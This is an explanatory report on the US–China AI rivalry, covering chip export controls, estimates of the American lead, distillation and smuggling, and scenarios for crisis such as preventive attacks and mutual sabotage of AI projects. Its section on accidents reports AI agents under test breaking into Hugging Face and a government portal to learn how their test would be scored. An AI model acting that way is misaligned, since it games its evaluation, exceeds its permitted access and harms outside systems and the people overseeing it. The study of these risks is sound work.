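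The United States made only a limited retreat, however. It kept its main chip controls throughout, and when it added the remote-access rule during the truce, China did not restore the mineral ban. The United States also had other motives for some of the relaxation. Officials such as David Sacks already favoured selling chips to China, and might have pressed for the H20 and H200 sales even if China had no rare earths.

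Supporters of the controls can argue that China had built these tools anyway and would eventually have used them. In 2010, traders reported that China had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute, though the Chinese government denied ordering this. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for making other countries' supply chains more dependent on China to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies. China passed its Export Control Law the same year. Its 2024 regulation on dual-use goods included a framework for controlling goods abroad that resembled the American one, as Covington (2024) noted six weeks before the December ban.

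The October 2025 rules also look too elaborate for ministry officials to have designed in the ten days after the affiliates rule, so the officials had probably drafted most of them already. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, said after the robot announcement that China was "systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its companies play a key role. A government doing that would want such rules whether or not Washington restricted chips.

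But some of this preparation was a response to earlier American measures. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Xi visited a rare-earth magnet factory within days, and by the end of the month China had announced that it would create its unreliable entity list. The Japanese case shows that China's interest in using minerals to apply pressure is older than the AI rivalry, but China might not have built as many legal instruments without that rivalry.

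Since 2023, China has made major use of its policy instruments against the United States only after American measures, sometimes within a day or two. When Washington suspended the affiliates rule, China suspended its October rules, and both countries kept their suspensions in place for more than a year. This is some evidence that restraint can achieve something, but it is weaker than it seems because the United States has adopted so many measures against China that almost any Chinese step would closely follow one.

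The most likely explanation combines the two readings. China would have developed most of these powers anyway, but American measures influenced when and how severely it used them. If Washington had held back on chip controls in December 2024, China would probably not have imposed the mineral ban. It would still have introduced the rare-earth licences in April 2025, because Trump's tariffs gave it a separate reason.

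The end of the truce on 10 January 2027 could provide better evidence of whether China is responding to provocation or taking an opportunity. If the affiliates rule returns and China then restores its October controls, either explanation would fit. If the United States keeps the rule suspended and imposes no new tariffs, but China restores its controls anyway, it would be much harder to argue that American restraint works.

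## Whether chip controls preserve the American lead

The United States could tolerate a lot of Chinese retaliation if its chip controls kept it well ahead. It is still ahead. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have followed about seven months later on average. But the American lead is much larger in compute than in model quality, because Chinese companies have found ways to do without many of the chips they can't buy. That makes it hard to say how much of the lead comes from the controls.

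### How large the lead is

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The average is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the older model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag grew to six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so the estimated lag also depends on whether an analyst compares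 a Chinese model with the next stronger American model or the next weaker one.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models only on hacking. The institute gave them 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as American models released four months earlier, and got as far in the 32-step attack as one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

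The table adds an American government estimate from CAISI and two later figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
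| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lead is probably somewhat longer. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep their best models in-house for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

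The much smaller gaps in news reports are often percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claimed about 3% in October. Such percentages are a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 95%, they are only two points apart, but the weaker one makes two-thirds more mistakes and might need many months to catch up.

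It isn't clear that the gap between American and Chinese models is still closing. AISI saw it narrow on hacking tasks, but Epoch's later figure for the lag on such tasks is at the long end of AISI's range. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

### Compute and use

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculated from past progress that this compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice what most tests show.

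A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling puts a developer ahead by a little over three months. A Chinese developer that doubled its supply of chips would gain only about that much time, and an American developer could give up half its compute and lose about the same.

A country needs compute to run its models as well as to train them. If both countries had equally good models of the same size, American companies could run about 16 times as many copies. This would matter a great deal if AI systems did most AI research, or if a government wanted thousands of them looking for flaws in a rival's software. A country whose released models are only six months behind can therefore be much further behind in what it can do with them.

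Chinese AI is doing better in adoption than in capability, partly because it is cheap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked, but the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers.

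Chinese AI models are widely used but haven't brought in much money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### Making chips at home

China's most direct response to a chip embargo is to make its own chips. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chip, the Ascend, and compensates for each chip's lower power by connecting very large numbers of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperCluster links hundreds of thousands of chips, and China has plenty of electricity to run them. In 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He admitted that they were less powerful than imported chips but said customers could rely on the supply.

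Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out that Huawei gave no sales figures and that nobody has independently checked the claim. Outselling Nvidia in China is also easier than it sounds, because by mid-2026 Nvidia's H200 sales there came to less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Xu said Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

Manufacturing is the main limit on China's AI chips. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using ASML machines that China can't buy. Chinese factories have to print fine layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and tends to spoil more chips. Huawei is trying to get around this with a design called LogicFolding. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* reports the company's claim that its new phone processors have 53.5% more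 transistors. A phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, so this doesn't show that Huawei can use the method for large AI chips at a reasonable cost.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and the United States bars the three main foreign makers from selling it to China. No Chinese company can yet produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory without saying who makes it. Over two months in 2026, Chinese chip makers raised the price of new AI chips by as much as 50%, which the Russian technology site CNews linked to the rising cost of foreign memory.

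The shortage could ease. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, has three factories that can each process about 100,000 silicon wafers a month, and its planned expansion could raise its total capacity above 600,000. It has reportedly begun trial production of a recent type of high-bandwidth memory.

### Getting more from fewer chips

Developers can also reduce the computing a model needs. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. Developers can also store numbers less precisely, so each calculation takes less memory and time.

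Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2 with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. V3.2 scored 146 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. But Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and V3.2 came out four months later, when developers knew more about how to build such a model.

Chip scarcity may not be the cause of these efficiency improvements. Anson Ho of Epoch argues that there is little reason to expect companies with few chips to find better methods sooner than companies with many, since more chips allow more experiments. American companies can also copy an efficient method once a Chinese developer has published it, and then use it on many more chips. More efficient methods therefore increase China's capabilities but don't necessarily close the gap with the United States.

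### Smuggling and renting

A Chinese company that can't legally import an advanced chip can buy one through a middleman who lies about the destination. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be about a seventh of the one million AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates China added that year.

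Buyers can also deceive chip manufacturers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, after companies working for Huawei concealed who the customer was. Many nominally Chinese chips in use since then have therefore contained Taiwanese silicon.

Renting chips was easier and, until November 2026, mostly legal. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for a model, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train it. Larger companies could use rented servers over the internet.

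Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support and in quantities that a large developer can't plan around, and the US government can cut off Chinese access to rented ones. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to do so for any large cluster. Ahmed cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity after the rental curbs, which suggests that some Chinese customers had already lost access. If customers keep losing access, the American advantage in compute should grow beyond sixteenfold.

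### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can save much of the cost of research by training their models on the answers of better models, a technique called distillation. A company sends a rival's model millions of questions, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. The company still needs chips, but far fewer than it would need to discover everything by trial and error.

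IFP estimates that China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind the United States, but that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, which is consistent with the results of most tests. However, IFP based the estimate on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. If Chinese researchers are more efficient than IFP assumes, distillation accounts for less of the recovered time.

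American companies say the copying is extensive. In February 2026 Anthropic described Chinese campaigns that had collected 16 million exchanges with its models, of which MiniMax collected about 13 million. In September it described an Alibaba campaign that had collected 151 million exchanges. Anthropic wants stricter policy towards China, but only it can see these records.

Graylin has spent 35 years in the technology business in China and the United States. In his Asia Society paper, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress. He notes that developers everywhere distil each other's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That share of papers shows that China has the talent to make progress without copying, but not how far behind it would be if it could not copy.

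Defences have improved. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less, because the customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes. A Chinese developer can copy those and run tests to see which code works.

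ChinaTalk concludes that if American companies held back each new model for six more months, the American lead might hardly change, because Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it. This weakens the claim that China would carry on at the same speed if the United States slowed down. The delay would shrink the lead more if Chinese companies depended less on American models than IFP thinks.

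### The case that controls backfire

Critics say the controls created a protected market for Chinese chips. Before 2022, Chinese companies generally preferred the best foreign products, whatever their government wanted. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in the journal *American Affairs* in 2024 that the controls gave these companies a commercial reason to work with Chinese suppliers. Graylin agrees, and adds that the United States will lose bargaining power as China depends on it less. He says the gap between the two countries' models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls have become stricter.

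Graylin's estimate of the current gap is shorter than any in the table above. The timing doesn't show that the controls failed, since the gap might have closed faster without them. He also grants that restrictions on chip-making equipment have limited Huawei and SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, in the near term, and that Chinese alternatives remain one to two generations behind.

Critics also worry that lost sales may leave American companies with less to spend on the research that keeps them ahead. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

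The argument that losing Chinese sales would leave American companies with less money for research is weak for Nvidia, which spent about $13 billion on research in the year to January 2025 and still made a profit of nearly $73 billion. It is stronger for the companies that make chip-making machines. Applied Materials, the largest American one, got 37% of its 2024 revenue from China. Chinese factories that learn to use local machines may also never switch back.

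### The case that compute is holding China back

Supporters of the controls cite Chinese developers such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other strengths can't make up for the shortage. Electricity is useless for training without chips. Chinese and American developers train largely on the same internet, and only about 1.1% of its content is in Chinese. Talent still mostly flows towards the United States, partly because a researcher with few chips can test few ideas. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

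China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and in 2015 published Made in China 2025, a plan whose targets for 2025 included making 70% of the chips the country used. China missed that target by a wide margin. The controls may have persuaded private companies to support the policy, as Triolo says, but they didn't create it.

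Supporters add that the controls should work better with time. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell to China until late 2023. R1's success in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of stricter controls. A stock of chips also becomes less useful as training runs grow. If the largest runs use four times as much compute each year, chips that are enough for one this year will supply a quarter of what is needed next year and a sixteenth the year after.

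Much of this dispute is about how soon AI will become decisive. A new chip industry takes many years to build, so controls look most useful to people who expect that moment soon and most harmful to people who expect the contest to last for decades. Qian accepts that compute is China's main constraint but doubts that widening the lead would make Americans willing to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

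### What would have happened without controls

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had if it had been free to buy American chips after 2022. It would probably still have had less than the United States, because its companies are much poorer. Suppose the difference in money alone would have given the United States four times as much compute. The controls would then account for the remaining factor of four, or two doublings. On IFP's figures, that is worth about six and a half months, before subtracting what distillation recovers. If money alone would have made the advantage eightfold, the controls would account for only one doubling, or about three months.

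The comparison is also harder to make because Beijing limited imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them, so part of China's shortage in 2026 was its own choice. Critics can say that China would not have done this if earlier controls hadn't led it to distrust American suppliers.

Better data on three things would narrow the disagreement:

- **Chip output and yield.** Yield is the share of chips that work. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The count also has to exclude chips built from stockpiled foreign parts, since those will run out.
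- **Cluster sizes.** Since China's chips are so scattered, the largest single cluster available to one developer says more about its next model than a national total does.
- **Delayed training runs.** The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had put off a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. In November 2026 Reuters reported delayed releases at Zhipu, according to Ahmed.

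The delays are the most direct evidence so far that the shortage hurts Chinese developers, though companies delay models for many other reasons. The critics' case would be stronger if Chinese factories produced far more chips with good yields and the gap kept closing. If the lag instead grew over 2027 while Chinese developers complained about compute, that would favour the supporters. Even then, the effect of the rental rule would be hard to separate from that of the defences against distillation, which American companies strengthened at about the same time.

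### How other countries have responded

The controls also affect countries that are not trying to overtake the United States. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have put only 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the group with free access to American chips. The European Commission objected the same day, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally that would have faced a cap, also complained.

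Many governments have since tried to secure compute of their own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 chips. The United Arab Emirates negotiated directly with Trump, and in May 2025 the two governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the Emirates might import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, but the first large American approval, in November 2025, allowed the state-linked company G42 to import the equivalent of only 35,000. India was subsidising a national pool of AI chips before the diffusion rule existed, so the rule can't have been the only reason for such programmes.

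Nearly all of this new capacity runs on American chips. A country that builds its own data centre is less exposed to being cut off from a foreign cloud service, but it still needs the US government's permission to buy more chips. Switching to Huawei has been difficult because the company can barely supply China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and her ministry withdrew the statement within a day. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, which helped the US government stop smuggling.

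China has had more success abroad with its models than with its chips. Any country can download the models, and factory output doesn't limit their supply. Graylin reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and says that Chinese open models are becoming the usual base for national AI projects in developing countries. Governments can run these models on Nvidia chips, so the United States may keep its hardware customers but lose influence over the software they use.

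## How the rivalry could lead to a crisis

No dispute over AI has yet brought the United States and China close to war. Both governments have relied on licences, bans and tariffs, which they can withdraw. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that competition over AI would lead to violence only if it gave leaders a new motive to use force and they decided that force was worth the risk of retaliation. Many warnings about AI and war include a good account of the motive but little about why leaders would accept that risk.

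A state might attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeds, or threats to sabotage such programmes might escalate. A government might also mistake an AI accident for an attack. Or a crisis over something else, most likely Taiwan, might escalate because machines were making military decisions. The mistaken accident has the most direct evidence, though only for the accident itself. AI agents have already broken into outsiders' computers without anyone ordering it, but no government mistook those break-ins for a rival's attack.

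### Attacking a rival before it gets ahead

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage even over a nuclear power. If so, China and Russia would have to treat an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. They couldn't wait for the Americans to finish it, because their nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might look less risky than waiting, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

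Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger disappears if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, if the project stays secret, or if the rival thinks it can win the race itself. They think secrecy is probably impossible for such a large project. But Chinese leaders may not see the threat that the argument assumes they will. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, partly through espionage, but notes that more of its influential figures doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them.

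In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios for a preventive war and concluded that it was unlikely in absolute terms. They think leaders would weigh four things: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark).

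Suppose, as an invented example, that a leader counts permanent defeat by a rival's AGI as a loss of 100 and the expected harm from attacking the rival, including the chance of nuclear war, as a loss of 30. If the attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival, it is worthwhile only if the leader thinks the chance of permanent defeat without it is above 60%. If the attack has a 20% chance of working, it isn't worthwhile even if defeat is otherwise certain. A leader who already expects war with the rival would be more willing to attack, because they would expect some of the loss of 30 anyway.

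Beliefs about AGI therefore matter even if they are false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Import AI points out that telling officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also give them a reason to attack.

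Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is uncomfortable for people who want an American lead for the sake of safety. If the United States reached AGI first and leads in AI are short, it might have only months before China caught up, and American leaders would have to decide whether to stop China by force. Chinese leaders could foresee this, so promises that the winner would be careful and benevolent might not reassure them much.

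States have attacked nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those countries had a nuclear weapon. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. China now has nuclear weapons that can destroy American cities, so an American attack on its AI programme would risk nuclear retaliation.

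### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, rejects the premise that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country with AGI might have a much larger economy and better drones, but it still could not safely conquer a nuclear power.

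Fearon thinks that to escape this, AGI would have to make possible either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, everything would go right only 37% of the time. An attacker could add some redundancy, but the defender could add decoys. A perfect missile defence would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in.

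Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon dismisses superintelligence partly because it is hard to imagine, and that this doesn't make it improbable. They also argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon accepts part of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to shoot. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their nuclear forces by building more weapons, which would also be dangerous.

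Rendall and colleagues give a simpler reason to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still a theory, and officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They seem unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they might change their minds if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed, so their disbelief could stop protecting against war when that protection was most needed.

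Fearon's argument also weakens the case for racing to build AGI. If nuclear deterrence survives, China has little reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to fear a Chinese one.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

Some strategists hope that fear of attack could keep both countries from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would expect them to sabotage its project. The three men believe the superpowers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

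The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that fewer people would be in danger if the threats failed and a data centre was attacked.

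For MAIM to work, each government has to know roughly what the other's AI project is doing. Governments would need spies or inspectors inside the projects, because satellite photographs of data centres wouldn't be enough.

A government also has to be able to disable enough of the project to make a difference. Destroying a data centre achieves little if the developer has copies of the model and spare chips elsewhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage the work. A company that improved its security for good reasons could prevent that monitoring and sabotage.

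The hardest problem with MAIM is setting the threshold for a strike. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that do AI research without human help. But AI agents already do a lot of the engineering at AI companies, and there may be no clear moment when human help stops mattering. Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer threshold, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, in peacetime, in response to research it only partly understood.

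Soon after the idea appeared, three RAND analysts criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argued that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, particularly without an obvious threshold. One of them restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

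Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make similar objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They think MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence because states would know less about each other's progress and be less sure that sabotage would succeed. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more hopeful and looks for changes that could make the threat work. In particular, states would need a threshold they could observe early enough to respond. That would mean acting against a project well before it was dangerous, which makes the threat more useful but harder to justify.

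Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, compared today's lightly regulated world with one where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as medium instead of high in the world with sabotage threats, because the threats would slow development, but they rated the risk of war there as high instead of medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI instead of either arrangement.

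The best-known case of sabotage of this kind is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It delayed the Iranian programme somewhat and didn't start a war, though American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks. Stuxnet shows that states are willing to sabotage a rival's strategic programme and that the victim may respond in a limited way. Iran carried on enriching uranium, however, so the case isn't evidence that the threat of sabotage deters states.

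In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest a less aggressive approach, in which the United States makes itself better able to withstand whatever rivals do with advanced AI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This could also reduce the incentive for preventive attack, because a state that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to risk a war to stop it.

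### An accident that looks like an attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test they were taking would be scored. Agents being tested also entered other outside systems that year, including an Australian government portal, but none of these incidents caused a crisis between states.

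The victims' countries had no reason to see the break-ins as acts of war, since Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally. But if the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators would have found American servers and hundreds of intruders working together. Investigators usually identify an attacker from the servers, the tools and the choice of target, so this would have looked like an intelligence operation. Hardly anyone would have guessed that the agents wanted information about a test.

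For nine days after the attack began, OpenAI didn't know the true explanation, so it couldn't have given it. A channel for reporting incidents between governments wouldn't have helped either, because the US government would have had nothing to report. Once OpenAI did explain, Chinese officials might have dismissed the explanation as a cover story. China's minister of state security was already warning in September that American models could threaten the country's infrastructure.

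In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within a month, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq, partly because officials waited for evidence of who was responsible.

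In Mueller's view, there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, because leaders still have to choose to fight. States also constantly break into each other's computers, and the victims usually respond with complaints, indictments or sanctions. But a misread AI accident would be much more dangerous if it shut down a power grid or disrupted military communications during a confrontation, when officials might not have a month to investigate.

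Experts disagree about whether uncertainty over hacking makes war more or less likely. Fearon thinks it could make war slightly less likely, since a commander who can't tell whether the enemy has penetrated his systems will be less confident about starting a complicated operation. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government that doesn't know its systems are compromised might enter a confrontation too confidently. Both effects are plausible, though a government that had recently suffered an AI accident would probably be more aware of its own weaknesses.

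Accidents also give governments a new excuse, because a state could carry out a deliberate cyberattack and blame it on an agent that had escaped from a test. As real escapes become more common, this lie becomes more believable, and it becomes harder for a rival to accept an honest explanation.

### Handing military decisions to machines

Competition could also push armed forces to let AI make decisions that people now make. If one side's systems can choose targets in seconds, the other side may fear losing the battle if it waits for human approval. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. As far as outsiders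 know, though, it relied on a few officers to launch the missiles.

A government could keep a person formally in charge and still lose most of the benefit of human judgment. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He doubted the report partly because it showed only a handful of missiles. An officer with less time, or one who had learned to trust the system, might have passed on the warning.

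Several experiments have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and co-authors had models play the leaders of eight invented countries. In each run, a single model controlled all eight for 14 turns, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up arms. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks, mostly with a version of GPT-4 that hadn't had the usual safety training.

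Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This result is the most worrying for a race, because both sides may think they are running out of time.

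Unlike those two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with people, in this case 214 national security experts responding to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the human teams broadly agreed on what to do, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

All three experiments show that governments should be very careful about taking military advice from a language model. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a war, because a model playing a game may behave differently from one advising a real government, and the game's designers chose which actions it could take. No government is known to have given a language model the power to launch nuclear weapons.

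### Taiwan's chip factories

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own and has threatened to take by force if necessary. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but doesn't say whether it would fight to defend the island. The dispute is much older than the AI rivalry, but chips give China and the United States another reason to care about the outcome.

American export controls may have slightly reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could freely buy the best AI chips made in Taiwan, China stood to lose a great deal if the factories stopped. China now gets far fewer of those chips, and the United States depends on the same factories to increase its lead in compute. A Chinese leader who expected China to fall permanently behind in AI could see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow American AI without bombing the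 United States.

There are good reasons to doubt that chips would decide the matter. American companies already have far more chips than China does, and they would keep them. China's technology industry relies on foreign machines and parts, and it would probably lose access to them in a war. China also could not expect to capture working factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which slightly reduces American dependence on Taiwan.

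AI might also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. But he guesses that AI would help defenders more overall, because an invading force has to expose itself as it advances. He also thinks the United States could use technology it already has to make its forces harder to hit.

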